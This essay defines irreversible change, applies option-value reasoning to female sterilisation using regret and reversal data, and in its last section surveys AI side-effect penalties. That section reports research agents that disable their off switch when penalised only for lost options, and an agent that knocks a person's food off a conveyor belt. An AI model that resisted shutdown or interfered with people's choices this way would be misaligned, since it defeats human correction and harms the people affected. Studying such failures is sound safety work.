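# Irreversible Changes to Human Lives and Minds: Which Ones Count and How to Define Them

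## What it means to say that a change cannot be undone

An irreversible change is, roughly, a change that nobody can undo. Lawyers, doctors and environmental regulators treat such changes with special caution. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on environment and development, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, point out that the governments applied this only to the natural environment, and see no good reason for that limit. Most people already apply the idea to individual lives. A surgeon, for example, takes extra care over an operation she cannot reverse. Engineers also try to build robots that do not make other states of the world unreachable. Anyone who wants to follow the seemingly sensible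 rule "Do nothing irreversible to a person" has to know which changes it covers.

Hair grows back within a few months of a haircut, a scar fades but usually stays, and an amputated leg never grows back. In all three cases, it will always be true that the change happened. That alone should not make a change irreversible, since a haircut would then call for as much caution as an amputation, and almost nobody thinks it does.

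### Why every act is irreversible in some respect

The barber's case generalises. A state description is the list of features by which someone decides whether two situations count as the same. Suppose the list is complete, down to every clock, memory and written record, and someone does something and then undoes it as carefully as possible. Afterwards, the clocks show a later time, she remembers what she did, and a bank may have recorded a payment. The complete description differs from the one before the act, so she has not restored the earlier state. The same is true whatever the act was, so every act is irreversible on a complete description.

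Whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it, and a narrow enough description makes any act irreversible by definition. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, illustrates this with everyday examples. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the afternoon is gone. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Even where divorce is easy, a marriage is irreversible in the sense that the two people will have been married for a time.

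Whether a change counts as reversible depends on which features the description lists. To reverse a change is to bring every feature on the list back to its earlier value, so adding a feature can make reversal harder but never easier. If $D$ and $D'$ are two lists with $D \subseteq D'$, and $R(D)$ is the set of changes that someone can reverse as judged by $D$, then $R(D') \subseteq R(D)$. Adding features therefore makes at least as many changes irreversible as before. With an empty list, every change is reversible, including death, because there is nothing to restore.

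Changing the baseline, meaning the situation with which one compares the result of an action, removes only some of the unwanted differences. If the baseline is the starting point, everything is irreversible, even sitting still, because the clocks have moved on. If the baseline is what would have happened without the action, the clocks make no difference, since they would have moved on anyway, but the memories and the records still differ. Any useful definition therefore has to ignore some differences outright.

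A definition of irreversibility doesn't help a person decide what to do if it counts every change as irreversible, or none. *Evaluating irreversible social harms* (Pols and Romijn, 2017) describes both extremes. In one sense all changes are irreversible because time runs one way, and in another sense none is, because with enough time, energy and resources someone could in principle undo the effects of any change. *Irreversible loss* (Spiekermann, 2022) addresses the charge that the notion is empty because all processes are irreversible, and offers a conception meant to avoid it. The charge seems right if reversing a change means restoring every detail of the earlier state, including the time, but people who warn of irreversible harm don't use the word that way.

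### Description and evaluation

Whether science could tell us which differences to ignore depends on what we mean by "irreversible". Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and says what each applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative.

The thermodynamic sense of irreversibility is the most clearly descriptive one. A process is irreversible in this sense if it increases total entropy, which is, loosely, a measure of how far energy and matter have spread out. Stirring milk into coffee is the usual example. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, call this a neutral scientific concept and note that irreversibility is normal on the scale of everyday objects. The concept therefore cannot separate a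 haircut from an amputation, since both increase entropy. A wider physical notion does not help either. *The many faces of irreversibility* (1989) argues that irreversibility is much broader than entropy increase and includes some biological and mental phenomena, whose common feature is that new states fan out towards the future. This may well be true, but a haircut also has that feature.

The medical sense of "irreversible" is harder to separate from value judgements. When a doctor calls kidney damage irreversible, she means that neither the body nor any treatment will restore the function of a healthy kidney. "Healthy" is a standard, and it determines which of the many changes in a kidney are worth mentioning. Whether damage counts as irreversible also depends on what medicine can do at the time. *Death and irreversibility* raises this issue even for death, since the possibilities of reversal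 always depend on circumstances.

In the economic sense, an irreversible expense is a sunk cost, money that the spender cannot get back. Advertising is the textbook example. Office equipment is partly irreversible because it resells for less than it cost, and a bank deposit is reversible. Given the prices, an accountant can calculate the unrecoverable part without making a value judgement. But the prices themselves reflect what people want, and anyone who uses irreversibility as a reason for caution also has to judge how large a loss must be to matter.

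### Two things people fear to lose

Sunstein accepts that irreversibility can make a harm more serious, because a harm is worse the longer it lasts. But the change has to be for the worse, and big enough to matter. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet it calls for no special principle. If irreversibility only made harms more serious, one could drop the word and talk about the size of harms. He thinks people who speak of irreversibility usually have one of two more specific losses in mind.

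One meaning of irreversibility is lost flexibility. Suppose a decision-maker is unsure how good or bad an action's results will be, expects to know more later, and can reverse one course but not the other. It is then worth paying something to stay on the reversible course, and economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value". Another meaning is the loss of something unique and irreplaceable. People who mourn an extinct species mean that they do not value a species, a friendship or a child on the same scale as money, so no sum, however large, would be a substitute. Sunstein adds that this does not make such things infinitely valuable, since people trade them off all the time and will pay only so much to protect a beach or see a friend.

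Sunstein thinks that lost flexibility fits climate change best and that unique loss fits extinction best. His later paper *Irreversibility* (2010) lists medicine and public health among the fields where the notion plays a large role, and both senses do apply to bodies. Suppose a surgeon amputates an infected leg today, when a test due tomorrow might have shown that antibiotics would save it. The patient has lost flexibility, and the loss was avoidable. Now suppose that all the tests are in and the leg has to go. No one expects to learn anything more, so the patient loses hardly any of the flexibility that comes from waiting for information. She still loses her leg, and we call that irreversible because of what the leg was to her.

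The two conceptions also differ in how much guidance they give. If irreversibility means lost flexibility, there is, at least in principle, a premium worth paying to keep options open. If it means unique loss, Sunstein concedes that it is difficult to turn into a rule at all. But even the premium may not settle the matter, because precautions also have irreversible costs, so the argument for keeping options open can favour either side. Less flexibility is also sometimes better, as it was for Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and live.

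### How researchers use the word

Research on environmental change caused by humans often uses the word "irreversible" without defining it. Buhr and colleagues read 996 articles in full and found 91, from 1997 to 2023, in which "irreversible" or "reversible" played a substantive part in the argument or the results. Of these, 74.7% gave no explicit definition, 18.7% left the time scale unclear or unspecified, and 27.5% contained warnings or appeals to urgency. The reviewers conclude that the word has become what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does.

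The 74.7% figure is not an estimate for medicine, because the reviewers left out research focused on human well-being. They also allow that specialists may share a definition that they never write down. But a distinction they found in the articles does carry over. Some authors use "irreversible" relatively, for a change that will not reverse on a time scale that matters to people, though it might over a longer one. Others use it categorically, for an end from which no return is possible, such as extinction. Even the categorical uses may be less absolute than they sound, as the reviewers mention that proponents of de-extinction technology claim to be able to overcome extinction.

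The definitions that the literature does offer differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, changed its definition between its fifth and sixth reports. In the fifth, a disturbed system is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the disturbance took. In the sixth, recovery must take substantially longer than the time scale of interest. The panel wrote both definitions for the climate, but a broken arm shows how they differ. An arm breaks in a second and heals in weeks, so the fracture is irreversible under the older definition, taken literally. Under the newer one, the fracture is reversible if the time scale of interest is a year, but irreversible if it is the few days before a pianist's concert. Both definitions count only natural recovery, so a cataract would be irreversible under either, even though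 surgeons routinely remove cataracts.

The reviewed articles also use different baselines. Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether the climate returns to its initial state. Schwinger and colleagues (2022) compare a climate that overshot and then had carbon dioxide removed from the air with a simulated one that never overshot. They count a feature of the climate as restored once its average falls within the natural variability of that simulation. This margin is a decision about which differences to ignore, and they deserve credit for stating it.

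### Seven questions for a definition

Pols and Romijn offer the nearest thing to a full definition for human affairs. They define irreversibility relative to a party, which may be one person or all of humanity, and set three conditions. The effects of the change will probably last for the party's lifetime or longer. The party lacks the capacities and resources to undo those effects and cannot acquire them. Finally, the change destroys something for which the party has reason to accept no substitute, or creates something that the party has reason to think has no functional equivalent. Their example is a 99-year lease of Tanzanian land to foreign investors. The lease may be irreversible for the farmers who used the land, because they will die before it ends, but reversible for Tanzania, which will outlast it.

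Making the notion relative to a party is an advance, but the lifetime condition is too blunt. By this test, a woman who loses her sight at twenty and regains it at sixty has suffered nothing irreversible. In their later paper, Pols and Romijn treat reversibility as a matter of degree, with full reversibility and full irreversibility as the rare extremes. They also note that the degree can change while the harm stays the same. For example, a community that loses its savings may no longer be able to repair damage that it could have repaired last year.

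Put together, these disagreements leave seven questions that a definition of irreversible change has to answer:

1. Which features must someone restore?
2. Who must be able to restore them?
3. By what means?
4. At what cost?
5. Within what time?
6. Compared with which baseline?
7. Who judges whether the restoration is good enough?

The question of who judges whether a loss has been repaired is easy to overlook. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, observes that a remedy sometimes exists but is not enough, and that outsiders may never be able to tell whether it is. Pols and Romijn give two useful cases. If I break your escargot tongs and buy you new ones, you have probably lost nothing you cared about. But if I cut down a community's sacred grove and plant another, the members may reply that it is not their grove, and I could not prove them wrong by counting the trees.

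Given answers to these questions, a change is irreversible if nobody relevant can restore the features that matter by the means, at the cost and within the time that the context allows. A change is permanent if nobody will in fact undo it, whether or not anybody could. For example, a scar that a surgeon could remove, but whose owner never has it removed, is permanent but not irreversible. Here are the answers for an ordinary scar on the forearm and for a leg amputated below the knee.

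| Question | Scar | Amputation |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Strength and movement of the arm; perhaps the look of the skin | Walking and standing; feeling in the foot; the leg itself |
| By whom | The body; a surgeon, for the look | Surgeons and prosthetists, working with the patient |
| Means | Healing, sometimes cosmetic treatment | An artificial leg and training; nothing regrows the limb |
| Cost | Little for use of the arm; more for the look | High, and it recurs for life |
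| Time | Weeks for use; a long fading for the look | Months for walking; never for feeling in the foot |
| Baseline | The arm before the cut | The healthy leg, or what the disease would have done |
| Judge | The owner of the arm | The patient; clinicians can measure only part of it |

For most people the scar counts as reversible, because they care about using the arm and the arm works. For a hand model, whose list would include the look of the skin, the same scar may count as irreversible. The classification of the amputation depends less on the list. Someone who listed only "getting from place to place" could call it largely reversible, but if the list includes the limb or the feeling in it, the loss counts as irreversible on every time scale that a patient could care about.

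We use the baseline to judge whether a change left someone better or worse off, which is separate from whether it can be undone. If the infection would have killed the patient by the weekend, amputating her leg saved her life. The amputation is still irreversible, but so is death, so a rule against irreversible changes gives the surgeon no reason to let her die.

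## Sterilisation: the value of keeping a choice open

Surgeons sterilise a woman by blocking, cutting or removing her fallopian tubes, which carry eggs to the womb, and they advise her to treat the result as permanent. Most women who choose the operation do not regret it, but some later want a child. Sterilisation is therefore a good test of one of Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversibility, the view that irreversible changes are bad because they take away flexibility. If that view is right, we should be able to say how much the lost flexibility is worth to a woman and when she is better off giving it up.

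### What it is worth to decide later

Economists first worked this out for land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers natural areas that people can develop but never restore. A planner who expects to learn more about what such an area is worth has an extra reason to leave it alone for now, even if she does not mind risk. Claude Henry published much the same result in the same year. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open while learning more the quasi-option value.

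Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a simple version with two periods. In the first, a planner either develops a tract of land (1) or preserves it (0), and development is final. She knows the first-period benefits $B_1$. The second-period benefits $B_2$ depend on something she does not yet know, $\theta$, such as whether a plant on the tract has a medical use. Suppose she preserves the land at first. If she will learn nothing by the second period, she has to pick the use that is better on average:

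$$V^*(0) = B_1(0) + \max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\ E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$$

If she will learn $\theta$, she can pick the better use in each case:

$$\hat V(0) = B_1(0) + E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\ B_2(1,\theta)\}]$$

The second value is never lower than the first, and the quasi-option value is the difference, $\hat V(0) - V^*(0)$. Developing at once is worth the same with or without the news, because she can no longer act on it when it arrives.

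Fisher and Hanemann apply this to a wild relative of maize from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, which breeders hoped to turn into a perennial crop. On their partly hypothetical figures, the expected future benefits were \$3.111 billion from developing the habitat and only \$0.763 billion from preserving it. The quasi-option value was still \$0.328 billion, so developing at once made sense only if it brought at least that much more than preservation in the first period. A large enough immediate benefit can therefore outweigh the quasi-option value.

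### A woman deciding in two periods

Suppose a woman wants no child now and thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she will want one later. Being sterilised is worth +4 to her in each period in which she wants no child, and −30 in the second period if she then wants one. Not being sterilised is worth 0 throughout. These numbers are hypothetical.

| Plan | If she never wants a child (0.8) | If she later wants one (0.2) | Expected value |
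|---|---|---|---|
| Sterilisation now | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 − 30 = −26 | 1.2 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then sterilisation without having learned | 4 | −30 | −2.8 |

Waiting until she knows what she wants is worth 3.2, more than having the operation now (1.2) or never having it (0). If she compares only "now" with "never", she should have the operation. If she waited and learned nothing, her best choice would be to leave things as they are, which is worth 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 3.2 − 0 = 3.2.

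She should wait only if the burden of waiting is no more than 2. Above that, waiting leaves her with less than the 1.2 she gets by acting now, even if the burden is still below 3.2. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how the two figures relate. Quasi-option value, here 3.2, is the value of learning, given that one has waited. In investment theory, "option value" often means the net value of waiting, given that one will learn, which here is 2.

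The result depends heavily on $p$, the chance that she changes her mind. Acting now is worth $4 + 4(1-p) - 30p$ and waiting to learn is worth $4(1-p)$, so the advantage of acting now is $4 - 30p$. Even if waiting does her no harm, she should act now whenever $p$ is below about 13%. So she doesn't need to be certain, and the argument from flexibility doesn't justify a doctor in demanding that she is.

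The main drawback of waiting is usually the risk of pregnancy. If an unwanted pregnancy would be as bad for her as unwanted sterility, an added risk of one in fifteen lowers the value of waiting by 2 units, which cancels its advantage. A good reversible method strengthens the case for waiting. Schwarz and Treder report in *Contraceptive Pearl*, a guide for clinicians, that IUDs (devices that sit in the womb), the contraceptive implant and vasectomy are about as effective as tubal surgery and have lower risks. For a woman who is content with an IUD, being sterilised might be worth only 1 more per period rather than 4, and she should then wait unless $p$ is below about 3%. But some women cannot tolerate these methods or do not want them, and for them 4 may be too low.

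Fisher and Hanemann stress their assumption that what the planner learns doesn't depend on what she chooses. That seems reasonable for a valley, since botanists can study a plant's medical uses whether or not anyone builds there. It is less safe for a person deciding about her own life, because some choices, such as becoming a parent, change the wishes she was waiting to find out about.

### When better information favours acting

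In this model, expecting to learn more can only favour waiting. Larry Epstein proved in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) that this does not hold for decisions in general. Depending on the shape of the payoffs, someone who expects better information may do well to keep less flexibility. In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Hanemann warns that some of the simple conclusions need changing once a planner can develop part of the land rather than all or none of it.

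A small change to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose the chance that she later wants a child is 0.3, and that in vitro fertilisation (IVF) would then cut her loss from 30 to 10. If she has to fix her whole plan today, planning on IVF whatever happens would be absurd, so sterilisation now is worth 4 + 2.8 − 9 = −2.2, and she does better to leave it. If she will learn what she wants before the second period, sterilisation now is worth 4 + 2.8 − 3 = 3.8, while waiting is worth 2.8. The prospect of learning makes the irreversible choice the right one, because she can use the knowledge after the operation as well as before it. The argument that she should wait because she will know more later is therefore incomplete unless it also considers what she could do with the knowledge in either case.

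### How many women change their minds

The best evidence on $p$ comes from the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization (CREST), which enrolled 11,232 women aged 18 to 44 who had the operation between 1978 and 1987 and interviewed them for up to 14 years. *Poststerilization regret* (1999) reports that the cumulative probability of expressing regret at an interview was 20.3% for women aged 30 or younger at the operation and 5.9% for women over 30. Other differences between the groups account for part of that gap. After adjustment for them, the risk was 1.9 times as high for the younger women. *Regret following female sterilization at a young age* (2006), a review of 19 articles, also found more regret the younger the women had been at the operation.

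Within the younger group, regret was much more common among women who had recently given birth. It reached 22.3% among women sterilised within a year of their youngest child's birth (excluding those sterilised straight after delivery), and 8.3% among those whose youngest was at least eight. It was lowest, at 6.3%, among women who had never given birth. Some doctors are especially reluctant to sterilise childless women in their twenties, but these figures give little support for that reluctance.

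*Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023* (Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues, 2026) used data from a national household survey. The share of sterilised women who said they "definitely" or "probably" wanted a reversal fell from 26.8% in 2006–2010 to 21.3% in 2022–2023. Up to 2019, childless women were much more likely than mothers to want a reversal, the opposite of the CREST pattern. But fewer than 1% of the sterilised women in those years were childless, so the finding rests on very few people. The childless women in CREST may also have been unusually determined, if they had to persuade a surgeon to operate in the 1980s.

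How researchers define regret matters at least as much as whom they ask. In *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, Danvers and Evans (2022) studied 1,549 women from the 2015–2019 rounds of the same survey and counted a woman as regretting sterilisation only if she had undergone a reversal or definitely wanted one. They found regret in 10.2% of the women overall, 12.6% of those sterilised between the ages of 21 and 30, and 6.7% of those sterilised later. In the 1982 round, according to GLOWM's *Sterilization*, an online medical text, 26% of sterilised women said they wanted more children, but only 10% wanted to reverse the procedure. With the payoffs above, a woman in her twenties would do better to act now if her chance of regret were Danvers and Evans's 12.6%, but to wait if it were CREST's 20.3%. I doubt anybody knows the payoffs or the probability well enough to say which is right for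 her.

A waiting period helps only if a woman learns something during it that would change her decision, and regret is often slow to appear. In an early CREST analysis, *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), only 2.0% of 5,022 women regretted the operation after one year, and 2.7% after two. The reasons women give for wanting a reversal are consistent with this. *Microsurgical anastomosis of the fallopian tubes after tubal ligation* (Sastre, Mínguez and colleagues, 2023), a review of reversal surgery, gives the reasons of 1,339 patients. The most common was a new partner (43.1%), followed by wanting another child (30.9%) and the death of a child (22.8%). On average, patients came back 6.9 years after the sterilisation. A month's wait gives a woman time to consider her present wishes, but she can't learn in that month who her partner will be seven years later.

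### What surgery and IVF can restore

The example treats sterilisation as final unless IVF is available, but surgeons can often rejoin the tubes. Berger, Thorp and Weaver (2016), in *Effectiveness of bilateral tubotubal anastomosis in a large outpatient population*, followed 6,692 women who had this operation at one centre in North Carolina. Of these, 69% reported a pregnancy and 35% at least one live birth. Another 598 were still pregnant when follow-up ended, so the true share who had a baby may be nearer 44%. Among women under 30 who had been sterilised with rings or clips, 63% gave birth, compared with 8% of women aged 40 or older whose tubes had been sealed with heat. Some of that difference is due to age rather than sterilisation, because even a woman with healthy tubes is less likely to have a baby at 42 than at 28. The right baseline is therefore the fertility a woman would have now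 if she had not been sterilised.

Sastre and colleagues pooled 22 studies covering 14,113 women and reached similar figures: 65.3% became pregnant and 42.6% had a live birth. In 6.8% the embryo implanted outside the womb, which can be dangerous. More than 10,000 of the women came from a single earlier review, so the 22 studies are a weaker independent check than they appear. The reviewers found no randomised trials. All these women had sought and obtained a reversal, which hardly anyone does. Across all the survey years that Chiang and colleagues analysed, only 0.6% of the women who wanted a reversal had had the surgery.

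Whether sterilisation is irreversible therefore depends on whether a woman can afford a reversal as well as on her anatomy. Women below the poverty line were more likely to want a reversal than those with the highest incomes, and they are also the least able to pay for one. A woman who can pay for the surgery may have a fair chance of having her closed tubes rejoined, but for a woman who cannot, the same closure is irreversible in practice. Surgical technique also matters. Removing the tubes entirely should prevent pregnancy more reliably than closing them, but it leaves surgeons nothing to rejoin.

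IVF remains possible even then, because doctors take eggs from the ovaries, fertilise them in a laboratory and place an embryo in the womb without using the tubes. Whether this reverses the sterilisation depends on which abilities the state description lists. IVF can restore "has a chance of bearing a child" but not "can conceive without a clinic". A woman who wants one baby with a new husband may care only about the first item, and may be glad that she needs no contraception afterwards, while a woman with religious objections to IVF needs the second. Van Seeters, Chua and colleagues add in *Tubal anastomosis after previous sterilization* that reimbursement often influences the choice between surgery and IVF. An insurer may therefore decide in practice which of the two items a patient gets back.

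We cannot use quasi-option value to choose the list of values, because we need the list to calculate it. Someone must first decide that wanting a child after sterilisation is worth −30 rather than −10. If we change the list, the loss and the advice also change.

### The thirty-day wait

US law requires patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to keep the choice open for at least 30 days between signing a consent form and being sterilised. Chiang and colleagues write that the federal government introduced the form in 1976, after the public had become more aware of involuntary sterilisations. Doctors had sterilised Black, Latina and Indigenous women by force. In the best-known case, a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilised two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, in 1973, when they were 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read,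 had signed with an X. In their case, *Relf v. Weinberger*, the court found in 1974 that other poor people had agreed to sterilisation under threat of losing welfare benefits.

A 30-day wait makes little sense as a way of capturing quasi-option value. Only 2% of the women in the early CREST analysis felt regret after a year, so very few can discover within a month that they will want a child. The rule makes more sense as a protection of consent, because it gives a woman time to get away from anyone pressuring her and to ask someone else what the form means.

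The abuses also expose a gap in the theory. A woman may be certain, and right, that she will never want a child. With $p = 0$ she has nothing to learn, so the quasi-option value is zero, and by the figures above sterilisation now is worth 8 to her. A doctor who sterilised her without asking would still do her a grave wrong, because he would take away her authority to decide. Lost flexibility cannot explain this wrong, since she had no use for the flexibility.

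Critics object that the rule now blocks operations that women want. More than half of these operations take place straight after childbirth. A Medicaid patient must therefore have signed the form during pregnancy, as *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception* explains, and that requires access to prenatal care. If she misses the date, she may never get the operation. A 35-year-old interviewed for *A qualitative analysis of Medicaid beneficiaries perceptions of prenatal and immediate postpartum contraception counselling* expected her pregnancy cover to end after her six-week check-up, and her next plan would not pay for the operation. The form may also not inform people well. Chiang and colleagues cite a study in which 34% of people who had read the form still believed the surgery was reversible.

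These are serious objections, but abolishing the wait would not remove every obstacle. *Reproductive outcomes of patients with unfulfilled postpartum permanent contraception requests* (Trompeter, Shelton and colleagues, 2025) found that of 388 patients who had a signed Medicaid form when they arrived at one hospital to give birth, only 39.7% got the operation.

### Regret on both sides

Regret cannot settle who should have the operation, even though it is the woman's own judgement, made with knowledge that she lacked at the time. A sensible decision can turn out badly. If $p$ is 10%, acting now is right by the figures above, but one woman in ten will still wish that she had waited. A woman's answer also depends on when researchers ask her. Danvers and Evans found that, after they adjusted for other factors, only a woman's age at the interview had a statistically significant association with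 regret, and older women reported less of it.

CREST's figures are also limited as a guide to policy because the researchers enrolled only women who had the operation. The figures leave out women who asked for sterilisation, did not get it and later regretted not having it. Doctors could therefore minimise the regret that CREST measured by refusing every request.

There is less evidence on women whose requests for sterilisation were not fulfilled, and it mostly concerns later pregnancies. In *One-year follow-up of women with unfulfilled postpartum sterilization requests* (2010), Thurman and Janecek reviewed the records of women who gave birth at a Texas university hospital in 2007 and 2008. According to HCPLive, a medical news site, 46.7% of those who had requested sterilisation and not received it were pregnant again within a year, compared with 22.3% of those who had never requested it.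 Trompeter and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with 15.0% pregnant within 18 months after an unfulfilled request and 27.1% in the comparison group. Each result comes from a single hospital, and patients or contraceptive practice may have differed between the two, so neither is a reliable national estimate.

In the two-period example, even a 15% pregnancy rate would make the expected loss from waiting 4.5, more than twice what waiting is worth, if every pregnancy were as bad as unwanted sterility. But some of the women may have been happy to be pregnant, and a medical record does not show how many.

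Interviews can show more directly what the women wanted. Gilliam, Davis and colleagues (2008) interviewed 34 low-income women from minority groups soon after a hospital had cancelled or postponed their sterilisation, and again six weeks and six months later. MDedge, another medical news outlet, reports Gilliam's figures for 34 such women. After a year, eight had had the operation, six were pregnant, and most of the others were using some form of contraception.

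The first wave of COVID-19 came closer to an experiment, because one hospital stopped doing the operation for reasons unrelated to the women's doubts. *Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* covers 45 of these women, 35 of whom had follow-up data on contraception at 18 months. Six of the 35 no longer wanted the operation, 12 had since had it, and 17 were still waiting. None of the seven women who had gone home with an implant or IUD became pregnant in that time, so waiting did them relatively little harm.

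Six out of 35 is 17%, close to the 0.2 in the example, but the sample is small, and a woman who no longer wants sterilisation may just be happy with her implant. The delay may have been very valuable to those six. But a doctor who refused all 35 women to protect those six would have overruled the other 29, who either went back for the operation or still wanted it a year and a half later.

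## Vases, sushi and boxes: measuring what a machine has put out of reach

To calculate a quasi-option value, someone must first decide how good or bad each outcome would be, for example by scoring wanting a child after sterilisation at −30. Some AI researchers have tried to measure irreversible damage without such numbers, by counting the situations that an action puts out of reach. They do this because they want machines to avoid breaking things even when nobody has specified which things matter.

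The machines are reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for carrying a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The agent will walk into the vase, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer can add a fine for breaking vases, but the room also contains lamps and cables, and she will probably forget something. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look for a single penalty that covers damage of every kind. At each step $t$ the agent receives

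$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the state the world is in, $a$ is the agent's action, and $s'$ is the baseline, the state with which the designer compares the result. The deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between the two, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance counts.

The method uses a penalty rather than a ban because some tasks require irreversible actions. An agent forbidden from irreversible actions could not make an omelette, since it would have to break eggs. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the small gain from the shortcut, but the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for the omelette.

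A designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately. This is useful because some of these agents' strange behaviors come from the baseline and others from the measure.

### From one lost state to all of them

The reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. If it is 0.99 and the quickest route takes ten steps, the reachability is $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. If no route exists, the reachability is 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the number of steps makes no difference, and reachability is the probability of ever getting from $x$ to $y$ under the best policy.

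The simplest deviation measure is unreachability, $d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent can no longer get back to the baseline. An agent that has broken one of a hundred vases has therefore already incurred the full penalty and has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

Krakovna and colleagues show this with a small simulated world called Box, in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, from which nobody can ever retrieve it, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Pushing it to the right is also irreversible in the strict sense. The agent can push the box back, but then the agent is on the other side of it and can't return to the exact starting state. Unreachability is 1 either way, so the agent takes the shorter route.

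Relative reachability fixes this by looking at every state, and not only at the baseline. If the world has $m$ possible states $x_1, \dots, x_m$, it is their average loss in reachability:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\ R(s'_t; x_i) - R(s_t; x_i)\big)$$

A room contains two vases, and an agent can break either. There are four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With $\gamma_r = 1$ and "both intact" as the baseline, breaking the first vase makes two of the four states unreachable ("both intact" and "only the second broken"), so the penalty is 2/4. Breaking both makes three unreachable, so the penalty is 3/4. In Box, pushing the box into a corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else, so it gets a larger penalty than pushing the box to the right.

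The measure is less sensitive to the amount of damage than these examples suggest. In a room with many vases, each vase that breaks halves the number of states that remain reachable, so the penalty for breaking $k$ vases is $1 - 2^{-k}$. The penalty is 0.5 for the first vase and 0.999 for the first ten together, so breaking another ninety adds less than 0.001. This is a milder version of the problem that relative reachability was meant to fix.

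*Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) trains a function on an agent's experience so that it tends to rise as time passes, and measures irreversibility by the size of the rise. This gives a result closer to common sense, since breaking a hundred vases scores about a hundred times as much as breaking one. The method also needs no baseline. But the score depends on whose experience the function learns from. If it learned from a master of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, it might rank whole vases as later than broken ones. Rahaman and colleagues avoid this by learning from an agent that moves at random. That is reasonable for vases but would be a bad choice for medicine, where a treatable broken leg would look permanent because random actions don't set it. Reachability, by contrast, assumes the best possible policy, so breaking a vase may incur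 very little penalty in a world that contains a kintsugi master who can restore it perfectly.

### Goals instead of states

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers often specify the wrong goal and have to correct it later. The correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed what the right goal requires. Nobody knows the right goal in advance, but an agent that remains able to pursue many different goals will probably remain able to pursue that one.

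Their attainable-utility penalty therefore uses a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, each of which stands for a goal that someone might have given the agent. Let $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ be the most that the agent could earn towards goal $i$ if it takes action $a$ now, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

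which the agent then divides by a scaling term, such as the total it could earn after doing nothing. If there is one goal per state, with a reward for being in that state, the values are essentially reachabilities. Turner and colleagues found that the goals do not have to be sensible. In a version of the Box world, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner. Random goals work because a box in a corner gets in the way of so many different things that one might want to do.

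The bars in the formula mean that the agent is also penalized for becoming more capable, even though the designers would welcome an agent that could serve the right goal better. Turner and colleagues penalize gains with shutdown in mind. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off in order to correct it. A switched-off agent can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch only increases what the agent can achieve. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this, but a penalty on all changes would heavily penalize it.

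Krakovna and colleagues also tested this and found the same pattern. When they measured the penalty against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, agents penalized only for losses disabled the off switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. The researchers warn that penalizing any change also makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want. A cure, for example, makes many things possible that were impossible before, and the agent would be penalized for every one of them.

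### Sushi: when the baseline is the starting point

The starting state is the most obvious baseline. It works well when only the agent changes things. Otherwise the agent is also penalized for changes other people make, which gives it a reason to stop them.

In the Sushi world, a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent has to get to a goal square, and can do so in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, every state in which the sushi still exists is out of reach. A penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline counts this as damage, so the agent knocks the dish off the belt. This is interference, where the agent avoids a penalty by preventing a change that someone else wants.

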